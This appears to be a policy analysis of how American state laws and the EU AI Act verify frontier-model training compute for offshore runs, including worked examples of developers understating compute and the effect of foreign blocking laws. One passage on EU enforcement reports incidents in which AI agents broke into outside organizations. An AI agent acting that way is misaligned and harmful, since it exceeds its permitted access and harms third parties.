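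Many important models now fall below this threshold, including most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models, as Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026). Anthropic would still be a frontier developer if it had trained just one model above the threshold. But the state laws require a transparency report only for models above it, so a developer can release a leading model without publishing a report.

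Suppose instead that the developer uses 40,000 H100s for the same 90 days at the same 40% utilisation. The total is 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which is over the threshold, and the four cases come apart:

- An American developer would have had to notify BIS wherever it trained. Under the state laws it has to publish a report when it releases the model, though New York's law applies only if the model has the required link to the state.
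- A foreign developer training in Texas would not have had to notify BIS. Its landlord wouldn't have had to report the cluster either, because 40,000 H100s are below 10²⁰ operations per second even at 8-bit speed. BIS could have missed the run entirely, although it took place in the United States.
- A foreign developer training abroad would have had no duty to BIS. It has duties to New York once it offers the model there, while the California and Illinois laws cover it on paper even if it has no customers in either state.

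The developer could escape all of these duties by understating its chip count by a fifth. If it declared 32,000 chips instead of 40,000, the formula would give 9.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. A rough power estimate could not reliably expose a discrepancy that small, even if the verifier could read the electricity meter.

The developer could also split the training between countries. California, New York and Illinois count the original run and later training together, so 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP in Riyadh followed by 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP of reinforcement learning in Texas makes 1.09 × 10²⁶, just over the 10²⁶ threshold. The developer could get under it by underreporting the Saudi part by 10²⁵ FLOP, and American officials could examine every log in Texas and find nothing wrong. The BIS proposal had no explicit rule for adding separate runs together, so under that proposal the developer might not have needed to lie.

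### Moving the cluster or moving the company

The standard argument for reporting duties based on nationality is that they still apply when a developer moves its cluster abroad. An American developer that moves from Texas to Johor still has to report. The standard objection is that a developer can escape these duties by moving its headquarters abroad. Duties based on territory apply to a cluster in Texas whoever owns it, but they stop applying if the cluster moves abroad.

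Both points are right, but moving a training run is easier than moving a headquarters. A developer can move its next run by renting chips in another country, as Chinese companies reportedly do in Southeast Asia. Moving a headquarters means dealing with staff, investors, taxes and government contracts, and would be an extreme response to a quarterly filing. If a government can have only one kind of duty and its main worry is that developers will leave to avoid it, a duty based on the company's nationality is the better choice.

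A reporting duty that follows the company is worse for verification than one that follows the territory. If the company moves its cluster abroad, it must still report, but inspectors can no longer reach the meter, the building or, often, the operator's logs. If the company moves only its headquarters, a territorial duty keeps all of that evidence within inspectors' reach.

A government can require reports both from its own companies everywhere and from every company on its territory. The BIS proposal came fairly close to this, and adding the words "or any entity training in the United States" would have closed most of the gap. Only a foreign developer with a foreign cluster would have been outside the rule, and a duty based on doing business in the country can cover that developer if it wants local customers. The EU covers foreign developers this way.

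Duties based on doing business still apply after both moves. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three state laws as a de facto national standard, because frontier developers will deploy their models in those states as well as the rest of the country. That seems right for companies that sell to the American public. The argument is less convincing for a developer that keeps its best model for internal research, or for a foreign developer that puts its model's weights online and has no office or assets in the United States. The foreign developer has probably "deployed" its model in New York, since the act's definition includes making a model available for copying, but New York would struggle to collect a fine.

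The fines are also small for companies of this size. New York and Illinois can fine a large developer $1,000 for each day it fails to file its statement, or about $365,000 a year. More serious violations carry penalties of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that. By comparison, renting the 40,000 chips in the example would cost about $173 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour.

Reporting duties can also start too late. The BIS proposal applied to planned runs, but a duty that depends on deployment may not begin until training is over. By then the developer may have returned its rented chips, and the operator may have deleted the usage records. California has a five-year retention rule for information that developers redact from their published documents, but it doesn't cover scheduler logs that were never part of those documents.

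### Subsidiaries and joint ventures

A company can weaken a reporting duty based on nationality without moving its headquarters. It can keep its staff and executives in San Francisco and form a subsidiary in Abu Dhabi to rent the chips and train the model. Under the BIS proposal, the parent could then have argued that no covered US person had conducted the run. If the parent's own engineers controlled the training from California, BIS could reasonably have disputed this, but it would have had to win that argument before it could rely on the duty.

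All three state laws define an affiliate as a person that controls another, is controlled by it, or is under common control with it, including through intermediaries. The U.S. House of Representatives' *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (June 2026) uses a similar control test. In the state laws, though, affiliates matter only for the $500 million revenue test. This stops a high-revenue company from using a small subsidiary to avoid being classified as "large", but it doesn't make the parent responsible for the subsidiary's reports.

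If the subsidiary trains the model and the parent sells it, the parent may still count as the developer. California and New York define a frontier developer as someone who has trained a frontier model, or initiated its training, and who has used or intends to use enough compute to pass the threshold. The parent could argue that the subsidiary did the training and used the compute. The state could answer that the parent initiated the training by ordering and paying for it. New York could also point to its definition of a "person", which includes a group of persons "acting in concert". That describes a parent and its wholly owned subsidiary quite well. The Illinois bill has the same wording.

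Joint ventures are harder to cover. For example, an American developer might own 49% of a company formed this year in Abu Dhabi, with several local investors owning the rest and nobody in control. The venture then trains a model with 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The BIS proposal wouldn't have applied, because the venture was formed under Emirati law. California's law would formally apply, but the venture wouldn't count as "large". The revenue test counts only the previous year's revenue of the venture and its affiliates. The venture had none, and the American developer isn't an affiliate because it lacks control. The venture therefore wouldn't need a safety framework or be subject to California's civil penalties.

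If one local investor did have control, its revenue would count and the venture might well be large. But if that investor is a sovereign wealth fund, as is common in the Gulf, it may not count as a "person". The New York and Illinois definitions list companies and partnerships, then add any other "nongovernmental" organization, so a fund organized as a company may qualify, but one that is legally part of the government may not.

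### What "ultimate parent" tests reveal

An ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership. New York and Illinois both use the term in their filing requirements, though New York's definitions don't include it. If the developer or its ultimate parent is privately held, the developer's statement must list everyone who owns at least 5% of it, along with certain former owners from the previous five years. If the company is publicly traded, the statement must list only owners of 50% or more. Developers must renew the statement every year in Illinois and every two years in New York. Both states also require a new statement when the ownership of the model or other reported information changes.

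A list of a developer's owners would help a verifier discover that a developer with a San Francisco address belongs to a holding company in Abu Dhabi. It is also useful when a developer changes hands, because the old and new owners may both have records. But to check an offshore run, a verifier usually needs to identify the subsidiary or joint venture that rented the chips, and neither state requires a list of those companies.

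Under the two state laws, having a foreign ultimate parent changes neither the compute threshold nor the reports that a developer owes. In chip licensing, by contrast, the location of a buyer's headquarters can determine whether a sale needs a licence.

A reporting rule could instead require the ultimate parent to report every run above the threshold by any company it controls, and to name the company that trained the model, the data center operator and the country. This would remove most of the advantage of forming a foreign subsidiary. The rule would still miss a joint venture that nobody controls, so it would also need a lower ownership test or a reporting duty on any partner that receives the model's weights. New York might be able to use its power to add reporting requirements to get this information from developers already covered by its act. The office would then know which company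 to ask for the scheduler logs, but it could not compel a company in Abu Dhabi to reply.

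## How the EU AI Act reaches models trained outside the EU

The EU's AI Act covers any developer that supplies a general-purpose AI model in the EU, wherever the model was trained. Unlike the American state laws, it also requires most developers to record how much compute they used to train a model and give the figure to the regulator on request. The European Commission enforces these rules through its AI Office and, since 2 August 2026, has been able to demand information, evaluate models, ask for their withdrawal and fine their developers. But it can use these powers only on the developer, and it cannot use them to send inspectors into a data center.

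### Who the Act covers

The duties fall on the "provider", which Article 3 defines as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name or trademark. Placing a model on the market means first supplying it for distribution or use in the EU in the course of a commercial activity, even for free. The examples in the European Commission's guidelines include supplying it through a download, a mobile app, a cloud service or an API, the interface through which other software uses a model. Under Article 2, the duties apply wherever the provider is established.

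The words "has one developed" cover a company that has another organization train its model, a case the American rules leave open. If a San Francisco company pays its Abu Dhabi subsidiary to train a model and then sells the model in Europe under its own name, the San Francisco company is the provider. When several organizations build a model together, the provider is usually the one that coordinates the work, though the Commission decides case by case.

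A provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative inside it before offering a model there. Under Article 54, the representative must confirm that the provider has drawn up the technical documentation, keep a copy for ten years and answer requests from the AI Office. If it has reason to think the provider is breaking the Act, it must end its mandate and tell the AI Office why. When a non-EU developer trains a model in Riyadh, the AI Office therefore has a contact in the EU with a legal reason to question the developer. However, the representative relies on the developer's paperwork and, like the AI Office, can't see the cluster.

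### Two thresholds

Under the guidelines, a model normally counts as general-purpose if its training took more than 10²³ FLOP and it can generate language or turn text into images or video. If training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, Article 51 presumes that the model matches or exceeds the capabilities of the most advanced models and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must then evaluate it, reduce its systemic risks, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure from attack.

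In the running example, a developer trains a model on 16,000 chips with 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP but declares 3,200 chips and 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The Act still applies, because the false figure is nearly a hundred times the lower threshold. The developer avoids the systemic-risk duties but normally still has to prepare the technical documentation, which must include a compute figure.

Open releases are an exception. A developer that publishes its model's weights under a free and open-source licence, and doesn't make money from the model, needs neither the technical documentation nor a representative unless the model poses systemic risk. By understating its compute to avoid that classification, such a developer could also avoid having to produce the documentation that should state the compute. The AI Office could still send it questions, but would have no documents to start from.

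### Notice before the run

A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model passing 10²⁵ FLOP, or of learning that it will. Developers reserve chips well in advance, so under the guidelines they should estimate the total before the large pre-training run, which gives a model its general abilities. A developer should notify the Commission at that point if the estimate is over the threshold, and otherwise keep tracking its compute in case the total later exceeds it.

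In the notification, the developer gives the compute to two significant figures, such as 2.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and describes how it estimated the figure, including any approximations. For an offshore run, early notification is probably more useful than the second significant figure, because the AI Office can then tell the developer which records to keep, as BIS could have done under its proposal.

This only works with developers that notify. The dishonest developer of the 16,000-chip model sends nothing, just like a developer with a small model.

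Because of the 30% error margin, a developer that reports 9.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP in good faith may have used almost 1.3 × 10²⁵, which is above the threshold. The AI Office would find it very hard to show that a developer in this range had lied. The developer in the example used five times what it declared, so the margin wouldn't account for the difference if the true figure became known.

Other counting rules make it harder to shrink the total without lying. The guidelines count every operation equally, whatever the number format, so a developer can't discount 8-bit arithmetic. They also treat everything the provider does to a model after the large pre-training run starts as work on the same model. A developer that starts training a model in Riyadh and continues in Texas has to add the compute from both places, even if it has already released the model.

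### Capability as a way around the compute figure

The Commission can also designate a model as posing systemic risk based on its capabilities, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of independent experts that advises the AI Office. If the developer in the example releases a model that performs as well as the world's best, the AI Office may not need to know how many chips the developer used.

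I think of this as the most practical answer to a false figure, but it only imposes the duties and doesn't expose the lie.

A high score doesn't show that the developer understated its compute, because better algorithms or data could also explain it. Designation also takes time, and until it happens the Commission doesn't expect a developer below 10²⁵ FLOP to comply with the systemic-risk duties.

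### What the developer has to write down

The Future of Life Institute's *Annex XI* page reproduces the Act's list of what the technical documentation must contain. Several entries bear on compute:

- the model's architecture and number of parameters
- the number of data points used in training
- the computational resources used, for example in FLOP
- the training time
- the known or estimated energy consumption

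The list doesn't mention the number of chips, the data center operator or the country. A catch-all entry for "other relevant details related to the training" might cover them.

A verifier can check these entries against each other, but a developer that lies carefully can make them agree. The developer in the example would have to declare 4 trillion training tokens instead of 20 trillion and keep its public summary of the training content consistent with the smaller number.

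The energy entry may not independently confirm the compute figure. A developer that doesn't know its energy consumption may estimate it from the computational resources used, so a false compute figure would produce a matching energy figure. The AI Office therefore needs to ask whether the developer measured or calculated the number. According to the European Commission's answers to common questions, the Commission can adopt a further act that sets out how to measure energy use. If that act required readings from the facility's own meter, the energy entry would provide a real check on the other entries.

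### Models outside the Act

**Internal use.** Under the guidelines, a developer that uses a model only internally still places it on the market if that use is essential for providing a product or service to third parties, or if it affects the rights of people in the EU. In its answers, the Commission puts "at least" before these conditions, so other internal uses might count too. A model that only helps its developer's researchers in California is probably outside the Act.

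The rules are less clear when a developer uses an internal model to make a smaller one for sale. Suppose the developer keeps the 4.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP model internal and uses it to generate 2 trillion tokens of private training data for the smaller model. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 1.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP to the smaller model's total. If the smaller model has 70 billion parameters and trains on 15 trillion tokens, its own training takes 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer could then accurately report a total of 7.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is under the threshold, because the guidelines exclude the compute used to train the parent model. The AI Office could argue that the parent was essential to the product and so was itself on the market, but the guidelines leave this unresolved.

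Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development on a model from the Act before the model reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately exempts models built and used solely for scientific research.

Article 2(8) is hard to reconcile with the duty to give notice before training ends. A developer could argue that training is an activity the article excludes, and that it isn't a provider until it places the model on the market. The Commission would answer that the Act requires notice as soon as a developer knows it will pass the threshold, and that this requirement would mean little if it applied only from release. The Commission seems to have the better argument where the developer already plans to sell the model in Europe. But its guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give an authoritative interpretation. If the Court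 sided with the developer, the AI Office might have no enforceable right to information until the run was over and the rented chips had gone to another customer.

Suppose an Abu Dhabi developer licenses its model to a company in Singapore, which builds it into a chatbot and sells the chatbot in Europe. Under the guidelines, the model is then on the EU market, and the Abu Dhabi developer is normally its provider. In its overview of the Act's enforcement, the Future of Life Institute finds a similar reading convincing but notes that practice has yet to confirm it.

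The Abu Dhabi developer can avoid this by excluding the EU "in a clear and unequivocal way", for example in the licence. The Singapore company then becomes the provider and has to document the compute of a training run that it didn't carry out and may know almost nothing about. The AI Office also sends its requests to the Singapore company, which never had the logs from that run.

Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. The Commission treats all versions that a provider derives from one large pre-training run as the same model, so a release with a new name may still qualify for the later deadline. Checking this can require non-public details of the training, including when the run took place, and for an offshore run those details come from the developer. WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's publication, recommends that developers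 document why they think the later deadline applies.

### How a false figure could come to the AI Office's attention

The developer in the example sends no notification, so the AI Office needs another reason to look at it. *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026) describes three new reporting channels available since August: a complaint tool for the public, a channel for companies that build on other developers' models, and a confidential channel for whistleblowers who work with AI providers.

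The whistleblower tool is the most promising of these for verifying compute, because engineers know roughly how many chips they used. Companies that build on the model see its behaviour and some of its documentation, but they have no particular reason to know the size of the cluster that trained it. The scientific panel can raise an alert by a simple majority, and the AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to use its powers. The panel can also ask the Commission to request information on its behalf.

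Enforcement is likely to start with a conversation. The European Commission's *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes "technical compliance dialogues" as the AI Office's first tool of choice and reserves the formal powers for cases where dialogue isn't enough. A dialogue could resolve an honest mistake quickly, but a dishonest developer would also learn from it which records to prepare.

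### Can the AI Office demand training logs?

According to the European Commission's *Article 91* page, the Commission may ask a provider for the documentation that the Act requires and "any additional information that is necessary" to assess whether the provider complies. The article doesn't mention scheduler logs or usage records, but the wording seems broad enough to cover them. A provider must notify the Commission if its model passes 10²⁵ FLOP, and the logs are the best evidence of whether it did.

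The developer could object that full logs go beyond what is necessary, since the guidelines accept estimates with a 30% margin. This objection would be somewhat reasonable if the AI Office asked for full logs in its first request. The Office could instead start by asking for the estimation method, the number of chips in each period and the average utilisation. If the answers didn't match the invoices, it could then ask for the logs, and the developer would find it hard to argue that they were unnecessary.

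Article 91 lets the Commission question only the provider. A data center operator in Riyadh has no duty to answer, and neither does the power company or the chip seller, so the AI Office has to rely on the developer's copies of the operator's invoices. The Act also sets no retention period for training logs, so the developer may reply that it no longer has them. The guidelines do expect providers to document their assumptions and uncertainties, so the AI Office can at least ask for that documentation.

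The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the detailed procedure. Providers have to sign the documents they transmit with a qualified electronic signature, which ties the submission to a person but doesn't prove that a log is genuine. The regulation also lets the Commission set the method and duration when a provider shares information in real time. A live feed from the scheduler would be much harder to falsify than a file the developer produces a year later, but the regulation only governs how such information is sent and doesn't clearly oblige a developer to provide a feed.

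In the example, a developer that received a request would have to admit to using 16,000 chips, invent logs and invoices for 3,200 (a separate offence), or claim that the other 12,800 were running experiments. The AI Office could test that last claim only with the logs for all 16,000 chips.

### Evaluations and the missing training cluster

If the answers are insufficient, the AI Office can evaluate the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* page lists two grounds for an evaluation: assessing compliance when an information request hasn't produced enough information, and investigating the systemic risks of models classified as posing them. If a provider falsely reports training compute below 10²⁵ FLOP, the AI Office can't use the second ground until the Commission designates the model, so it would have to begin with an information request.

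Article 92 allows access through APIs "or further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code". Article 2 of the implementing regulation adds to this. Access may include:

- internal access and the model's weights
- the infrastructure used for "hosting" the model
- the ability to inspect and modify the system's state during an interaction
- every level of access that the provider gives its own employees

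The Commission can also require the provider to switch off any logging that would track what the evaluators look at, which makes it harder for the provider to tailor its answers to the evaluators' interests.

The list doesn't include the training cluster, its logs or its electricity meter. Hosting a model usually means storing it and running it for users, often in a different building from where it was trained. A developer could train in Riyadh, host in Frankfurt and give the AI Office everything on the list without showing it anything in Saudi Arabia.

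Two arguments support broader access. The first is that the list begins with "may include", so it isn't exhaustive, and the provider has to give access to all elements of the model needed for the evaluation. The second, better argument relies on employee-level access. Engineers usually monitor a training run from their desks, through dashboards and scheduler accounts, so an evaluator with the same account could read the same records from Brussels. But both texts concern access to a model, and a cluster's logs aren't part of a model. An implementing regulation also can't give the Commission powers that the Act doesn't contain. It therefore seems safer for the AI Office to demand logs under Article 91 and use Article 92 to test whether they are consistent with the model.

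An evaluator could learn a lot from that test. With the weights, the evaluator can count the parameters, which gives one of the two inputs to the six-times rule. The source code may include the training settings, and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model and its training state) often records the number of steps completed. If each step processes 16 million tokens, 4 trillion tokens take 250,000 steps and 20 trillion take 1.25 million. A checkpoint from step 1,200,000 would be very hard to reconcile with the declaration. The developer could delete or renumber its checkpoints, but it would also have to alter the settings, the code's history and the logs to match.

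The Commission can appoint outside experts for this work. They must be independent of the provider, and the Commission looks at their contracts from at least the previous 12 months. This kind of evaluation would need people who understand large training clusters as well as people who can test a model's behaviour.

### Inspections in other EU laws

The AI Act's rules on general-purpose models don't give the Commission the inspection powers it has in other fields. In competition cases, Regulation 1/2003 allows its officials to enter a company's premises, copy records, seal rooms and ask staff for explanations. The Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, gives it similar powers over very large platforms and also lets it demand explanations of their algorithms and IT systems.

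| | AI Act (general-purpose models) | Digital Services Act (very large platforms) | Competition law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must answer requests | The provider | The platform, and other businesses that may know about the suspected breach | Companies and their associations |
| Entry to premises in the EU | No | Yes | Yes |
| Explanations from staff on site | No | Yes | Yes |
| Highest fine for a breach | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | 6% of turnover | 10% of turnover |
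| Highest fine for false information | The same | 1% of turnover | 1% of turnover |

As adopted in 2024, Article 75 of the AI Act gave the AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority, including on-site inspection, over AI systems whose developer also made the underlying model. But these powers are for checking the system, such as a chatbot, and using them to check the compute used to train the model would be hard to justify.

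Inspection powers end at the EU's border, so they wouldn't get EU officials into a data center in Riyadh. They would help when a developer has staff in Europe. If an engineer in Paris can open the Saudi cluster's scheduler logs, inspectors who arrive unannounced could copy the logs before anyone has time to change them. The case of Nuctech, a Chinese maker of security scanners, is a partial precedent. During a 2024 foreign-subsidy inspection of its Polish and Dutch offices, the Commission asked for employees' mailboxes stored in China, and the EU courts refused to suspend the demand. Inspectors would find little if a developer's only presence in the EU were an authorised representative.

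### Withdrawal and fines

According to the European Commission's *Article 93* page, the Commission can ask a provider to correct its technical documentation, to reduce a systemic risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses faces a fine. Withdrawal would hurt a company that sells access through an API, but it does little once people have downloaded a model's published weights.

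The implementing regulation also lets the Commission take interim measures in urgent cases, including keeping a model off the market. The Commission needs only prima facie evidence of a breach, meaning that the evidence points to one on first examination, which would help when it can't get access to the meter and logs. It must also find a risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects, and an understated compute figure doesn't show this by itself.

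If a provider of a model with systemic risk offers commitments to reduce that risk, such as letting an auditor examine its foreign clusters, the Commission can make them binding. The developer in the example denies that its model poses systemic risk, so the Commission would first have to designate it as a model with systemic risk.

Fines can reach 3% of the provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The same ceiling applies to ignoring a request and to supplying incorrect, incomplete or misleading information (European Commission, *Article 101*). Article 101 sets no lower ceiling for failures to provide information or access, although *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives one of 1% or €7.5 million. Article 99 sets those amounts for misleading national authorities.

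A provider with €5 billion in turnover could therefore face a fine of up to €150 million for sending false logs. A new joint venture with no revenue could face at most €15 million, unless the Commission could count its owners' turnover, which Article 101 doesn't mention. At $2 per chip-hour, renting the 16,000 chips for 90 days would cost about $69 million, so the venture might treat the fine as a modest extra cost.

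To fine a provider, the Commission must also show that the provider acted intentionally or negligently, send it preliminary findings and give it at least 21 days to respond. The Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission has five years to act, and each formal step restarts that period, normally up to a total of ten years. A data center operator may delete its usage records long before the period ends.

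If the developer in the example refuses to hand over logs that it has, the Commission can fine it for the refusal alone. If it hands over a consistent set of forged logs, the Commission needs an outside record or a witness to show that they are false. The guidelines also allow a fine for failing to notify, but that requires proof that the model passed 10²⁵ FLOP.

### The first four months of enforcement

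The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after its powers took effect, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model providers. Mätzler writes that providers of models with systemic risk received extra questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that the requests covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reports that they went to dozens of companies.

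The Commission has since concentrated on incidents in which AI agents broke into outside organizations. On 11 September its spokesman said it could restrict, withdraw or even recall models in extreme cases (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). In October it emerged that the AI Office had sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after finding their voluntary disclosures insufficient (Bot Mutiny, 2026, *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic*). The same article notes that legal experts dispute whether the Act covers the incidents. More questions followed in November. As of early December, there seem to be no public reports of a formal evaluation, a withdrawal or a fine under these powers, or of a request about training compute.

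Fines would be unusual this early. Christoph points out that the Commission opened cases under the Digital Services Act within months but imposed no fines in the first year. He also considers the AI Office badly under-resourced. The unit that oversees models with systemic risk is small. He cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain that recommends at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. Reading replies from dozens of companies is already a lot of work for a small unit, and reconstructing a training run from its logs would add more.

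Under the guidelines, the AI Office places more trust in developers that sign the voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, and those that don't sign can expect more requests. The office doesn't base its scrutiny on where a model was trained, so a signatory that trains in Johor may face fewer questions than a non-signatory that trains in Finland, even though the signatory's compute figure is much harder to check.

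In November, Pour Demain, two other organizations, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers wrote to EU leaders about this reliance on what developers declare. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that they want the EU to build the capacity to verify developers' claims, including those about compute. More staff would help the AI Office find contradictions in a developer's file, but wouldn't give it access to the data center operator's logs or the power company's readings.

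## Laws that keep training records in the host country

Blocking laws can make it illegal for a developer to answer a foreign verifier without permission or outside official channels. Legislators wrote these laws mostly with lawsuits, tax investigations and sanctions in mind, but several are broad enough to cover the records of a training run.

| Law | Training records it could cover | What makes disclosure lawful | Highest penalty |
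|---|---|---|---|
| China, Data Security Law, Article 36 | Any data stored in China | Approval from the "competent authorities" | RMB 5 million and loss of the business licence |
| China, Personal Information Protection Law, Article 41 | Names and user accounts in logs stored in China | The same | RMB 50 million or 5% of turnover |
| France, 1968 statute | Economic, commercial, industrial, financial or technical information | A treaty channel | €90,000 for a company |
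| Switzerland, Criminal Code, Article 271 | Any record that someone collects or hands over for a foreign state | A federal permit or official assistance between states | Three years in prison, possibly more in serious cases |
| EU, GDPR, Article 48 | Names and user accounts | An international agreement or another legal ground for transfer | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover |

### China

Article 36 of the National People's Congress' *Data Security Law of the People's Republic of China* (2021) is the broadest of these. Without official approval, nobody in China may give data stored in the country to an overseas "judicial or law enforcement body". The data doesn't have to be personal or secret, so chip lists, scheduler logs and meter readings on a server in China all count. It doesn't matter where the training took place. If a Chinese developer trains a model in Johor, Article 36 applies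 to logs kept in Shenzhen but doesn't seem to apply to logs kept only in Johor.

Gibson Dunn (2021) pointed out that the law neither identifies the authority that grants approval nor explains how to apply for it. A company that discloses data without approval can be fined up to RMB 1 million, or up to RMB 5 million (about $780,000 at the 2021 exchange rate) if the consequences are serious.

Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law applies the same rule to personal information (translated in DigiChina's *Personal Information Protection Law of the People's Republic of China*, 2021). This adds little to the restrictions on verifying compute, because the personal information in a scheduler log is mostly usernames, which the developer can remove without changing the compute total.

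In April 2026, China added stronger State Council regulations that let the government declare that a foreign measure improperly reaches into China (translated in full in Geopolitechs' *China Unveils New Rules to Crack Down on “Malicious Entities”*). After such a declaration, nobody may carry out the measure or help with it, and Chinese companies that suffer losses because somebody complied can sue. Anyone who defies a specific prohibition order faces fines and limits on trade, travel and data transfers.

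### France, Switzerland and the EU

The French litigators Rouhette, Barda and Aramouni describe two main bans in the French statute. Article 1 bis forbids anyone to request or disclose the kinds of information in the table for use in foreign proceedings, except through international cooperation channels. Article 1 forbids French nationals, residents and company representatives to give foreign authorities information that could harm France's sovereignty, security or fundamental economic interests. Article 1 bis probably does not cover a developer's routine filing of a compute figure, because there are no proceedings yet, but it would probably cover a demand for scheduler logs during an investigation.

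Rouhette and colleagues object to the name "blocking statute" because the French law sends requests through treaty channels instead of stopping them. Their objection is fair for lawsuits, which can use the Hague Evidence Convention of 1970, but the convention covers only civil and commercial matters, so a regulator investigating training compute couldn't normally use it. At a 2023 Paris roundtable summarised by Skadden (2024), Société Générale's head of litigation said that French companies still face conflicting duties in areas where no treaty exists, and compute reporting seems to be one of them. The statute is mainly a problem for American verifiers, because treaties, and therefore EU law, override it.

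Article 271 of the *Swiss Criminal Code* (1937) makes it a crime to do a foreign state's official work on Swiss territory without permission, or to help someone do it. The Swiss model Apertus was trained at a computing center in Lugano. If the AI Office sent an expert there to count chips without Swiss permission, the expert and any staff who helped could be committing a crime.

Sending documents abroad can also be an offence. In 2021 the Federal Supreme Court ruled that people may hand over directly only information that they are free to deal with as they choose (Müller, *New Precedent Does Not Provide Clear Guidance*, 2021). A developer could probably send its own chip count under that ruling, but an operator would have a weaker case for sending its logs about a tenant.

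Article 48 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, makes a foreign order to hand over personal data enforceable only if it is based on an international agreement. Article 48 still allows transfers on the GDPR's other grounds, although Alerion Avocats' *French Blocking Statute, a revival* describes it as a ban on such transfers. An American verifier checking a training run in Finland could avoid most of the problem by asking for logs without usernames.

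### The Gulf and Southeast Asia

The data protection laws of the UAE, Saudi Arabia, Malaysia and Singapore cover information about people, not chip counts or meter readings. None of the four countries seems to have a general ban like China's Article 36. Secrecy offences, state-security laws and contracts are more likely to obstruct a verifier.

In the UAE, Article 432 of the penal code punishes people who reveal a secret learned through their work. The minimum penalty is a year in prison or a fine of AED 20,000. Disclosure isn't an offence if the person the secret belongs to consents, so a developer renting chips at Stargate UAE could authorise the operator to release its scheduler logs. The operator would decide whether to disclose its own secrets, such as the layout of the site or the price it pays for power.

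State-linked records are harder to share, because a tenant can't waive the state's secrecy. A Saudi law of 2011 sets prison terms of up to 20 years for disclosing classified information, which includes documents that state agencies produce or receive if their release would harm the state's security or interests. It is unclear how far the law applies to Humain, which the state's investment fund owns. Humain's scheduler logs look like ordinary business records, but its correspondence with a ministry about grid capacity might be classified. The Official Secrets Acts of Malaysia and Singapore raise a similar problem for government papers, but they wouldn't normally cover a private operator's logs in Johor.

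Contracts probably restrict access to more records than any of these laws do. An operator usually promises to keep its customers' usage confidential, and the customer promises the same about the site. Such clauses often allow disclosure that the law requires, but an operator in Riyadh could reasonably argue that a request from the EU isn't legally binding in Saudi Arabia. The developer can solve this by naming the verifier in the rental contract and allowing the operator to answer its questions. This is easier to arrange before the training run, because afterwards a developer with something to hide has a reason to refuse consent.

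### Saudi data embassies

In April 2025, Saudi Arabia's technology regulator published a draft Global AI Hub Law that would let some data centers in the country host a foreign entity's data and systems under a foreign country's law, an arrangement called a "data embassy" (Clyde & Co, *Saudi Arabia releases a draft Global AI Hub Law redefining digital jurisdiction*, 2025). Estonia and Luxembourg made the first such arrangement in 2017 (Reed Smith, *A new framework for data embassies*).

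Saudi Arabia's draft Global AI Hub Law has three kinds of hub. The guest country alone would run a private hub, as DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia introduces a draft Global AI Hub Law* (2025) explains. TransPerfect Legal's *Saudi Arabia’s Global AI Hub Law* describes the other two. An outside operator would run an extended hub under shared oversight. In a virtual hub, an approved provider would host a customer's systems under the law of the customer's home country.

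A private hub could remove most of the legal obstacle for a verifier from the guest country, because that country's law would apply to the scheduler logs. The verifier might still need Saudi help to read the power company's meter. A commercial developer such as xAI would more likely use one of the other two types of hub. It is still unclear how Saudi courts would assist in extended hubs, according to Introl's *Saudi Arabia Pioneers Data Embassies as First G20 Nation*.

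Placing a hub under the law of the developer's home country would do little to help verifiers from other countries. If an American developer trained in a Saudi hub under US law, for example, a European verifier would have to deal with American law instead of Saudi law.

The proposed hub law may have stalled. According to Introl, the final text was still unpublished in December 2025. In July 2026, DGA Group's *Saudi Arabia’s New Digital Economy* (2026) did not include the law in its list of new Saudi AI measures.

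### How American courts weigh a foreign ban

The leading American case is *Société Nationale Industrielle Aérospatiale* (1987). After a French-built plane crashed in Iowa, injured people sued the manufacturers and asked for documents. The manufacturers replied that the French statute allowed them to send documents only through the Hague Convention. The Supreme Court held that the convention is optional and that a blocking law doesn't take away an American court's power to order a party to produce documents.

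The Court did tell judges to consider comity, the respect that one country's courts owe to another country's laws. It pointed to five factors:

- how important the records are to the case
- how specific the request is
- whether the information originated in the United States
- whether there is another way to get it
- how much a refusal would harm American interests, compared with the harm that disclosure would do to the other country's interests

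Many lower courts also consider the hardship to the company and whether it acted in good faith.

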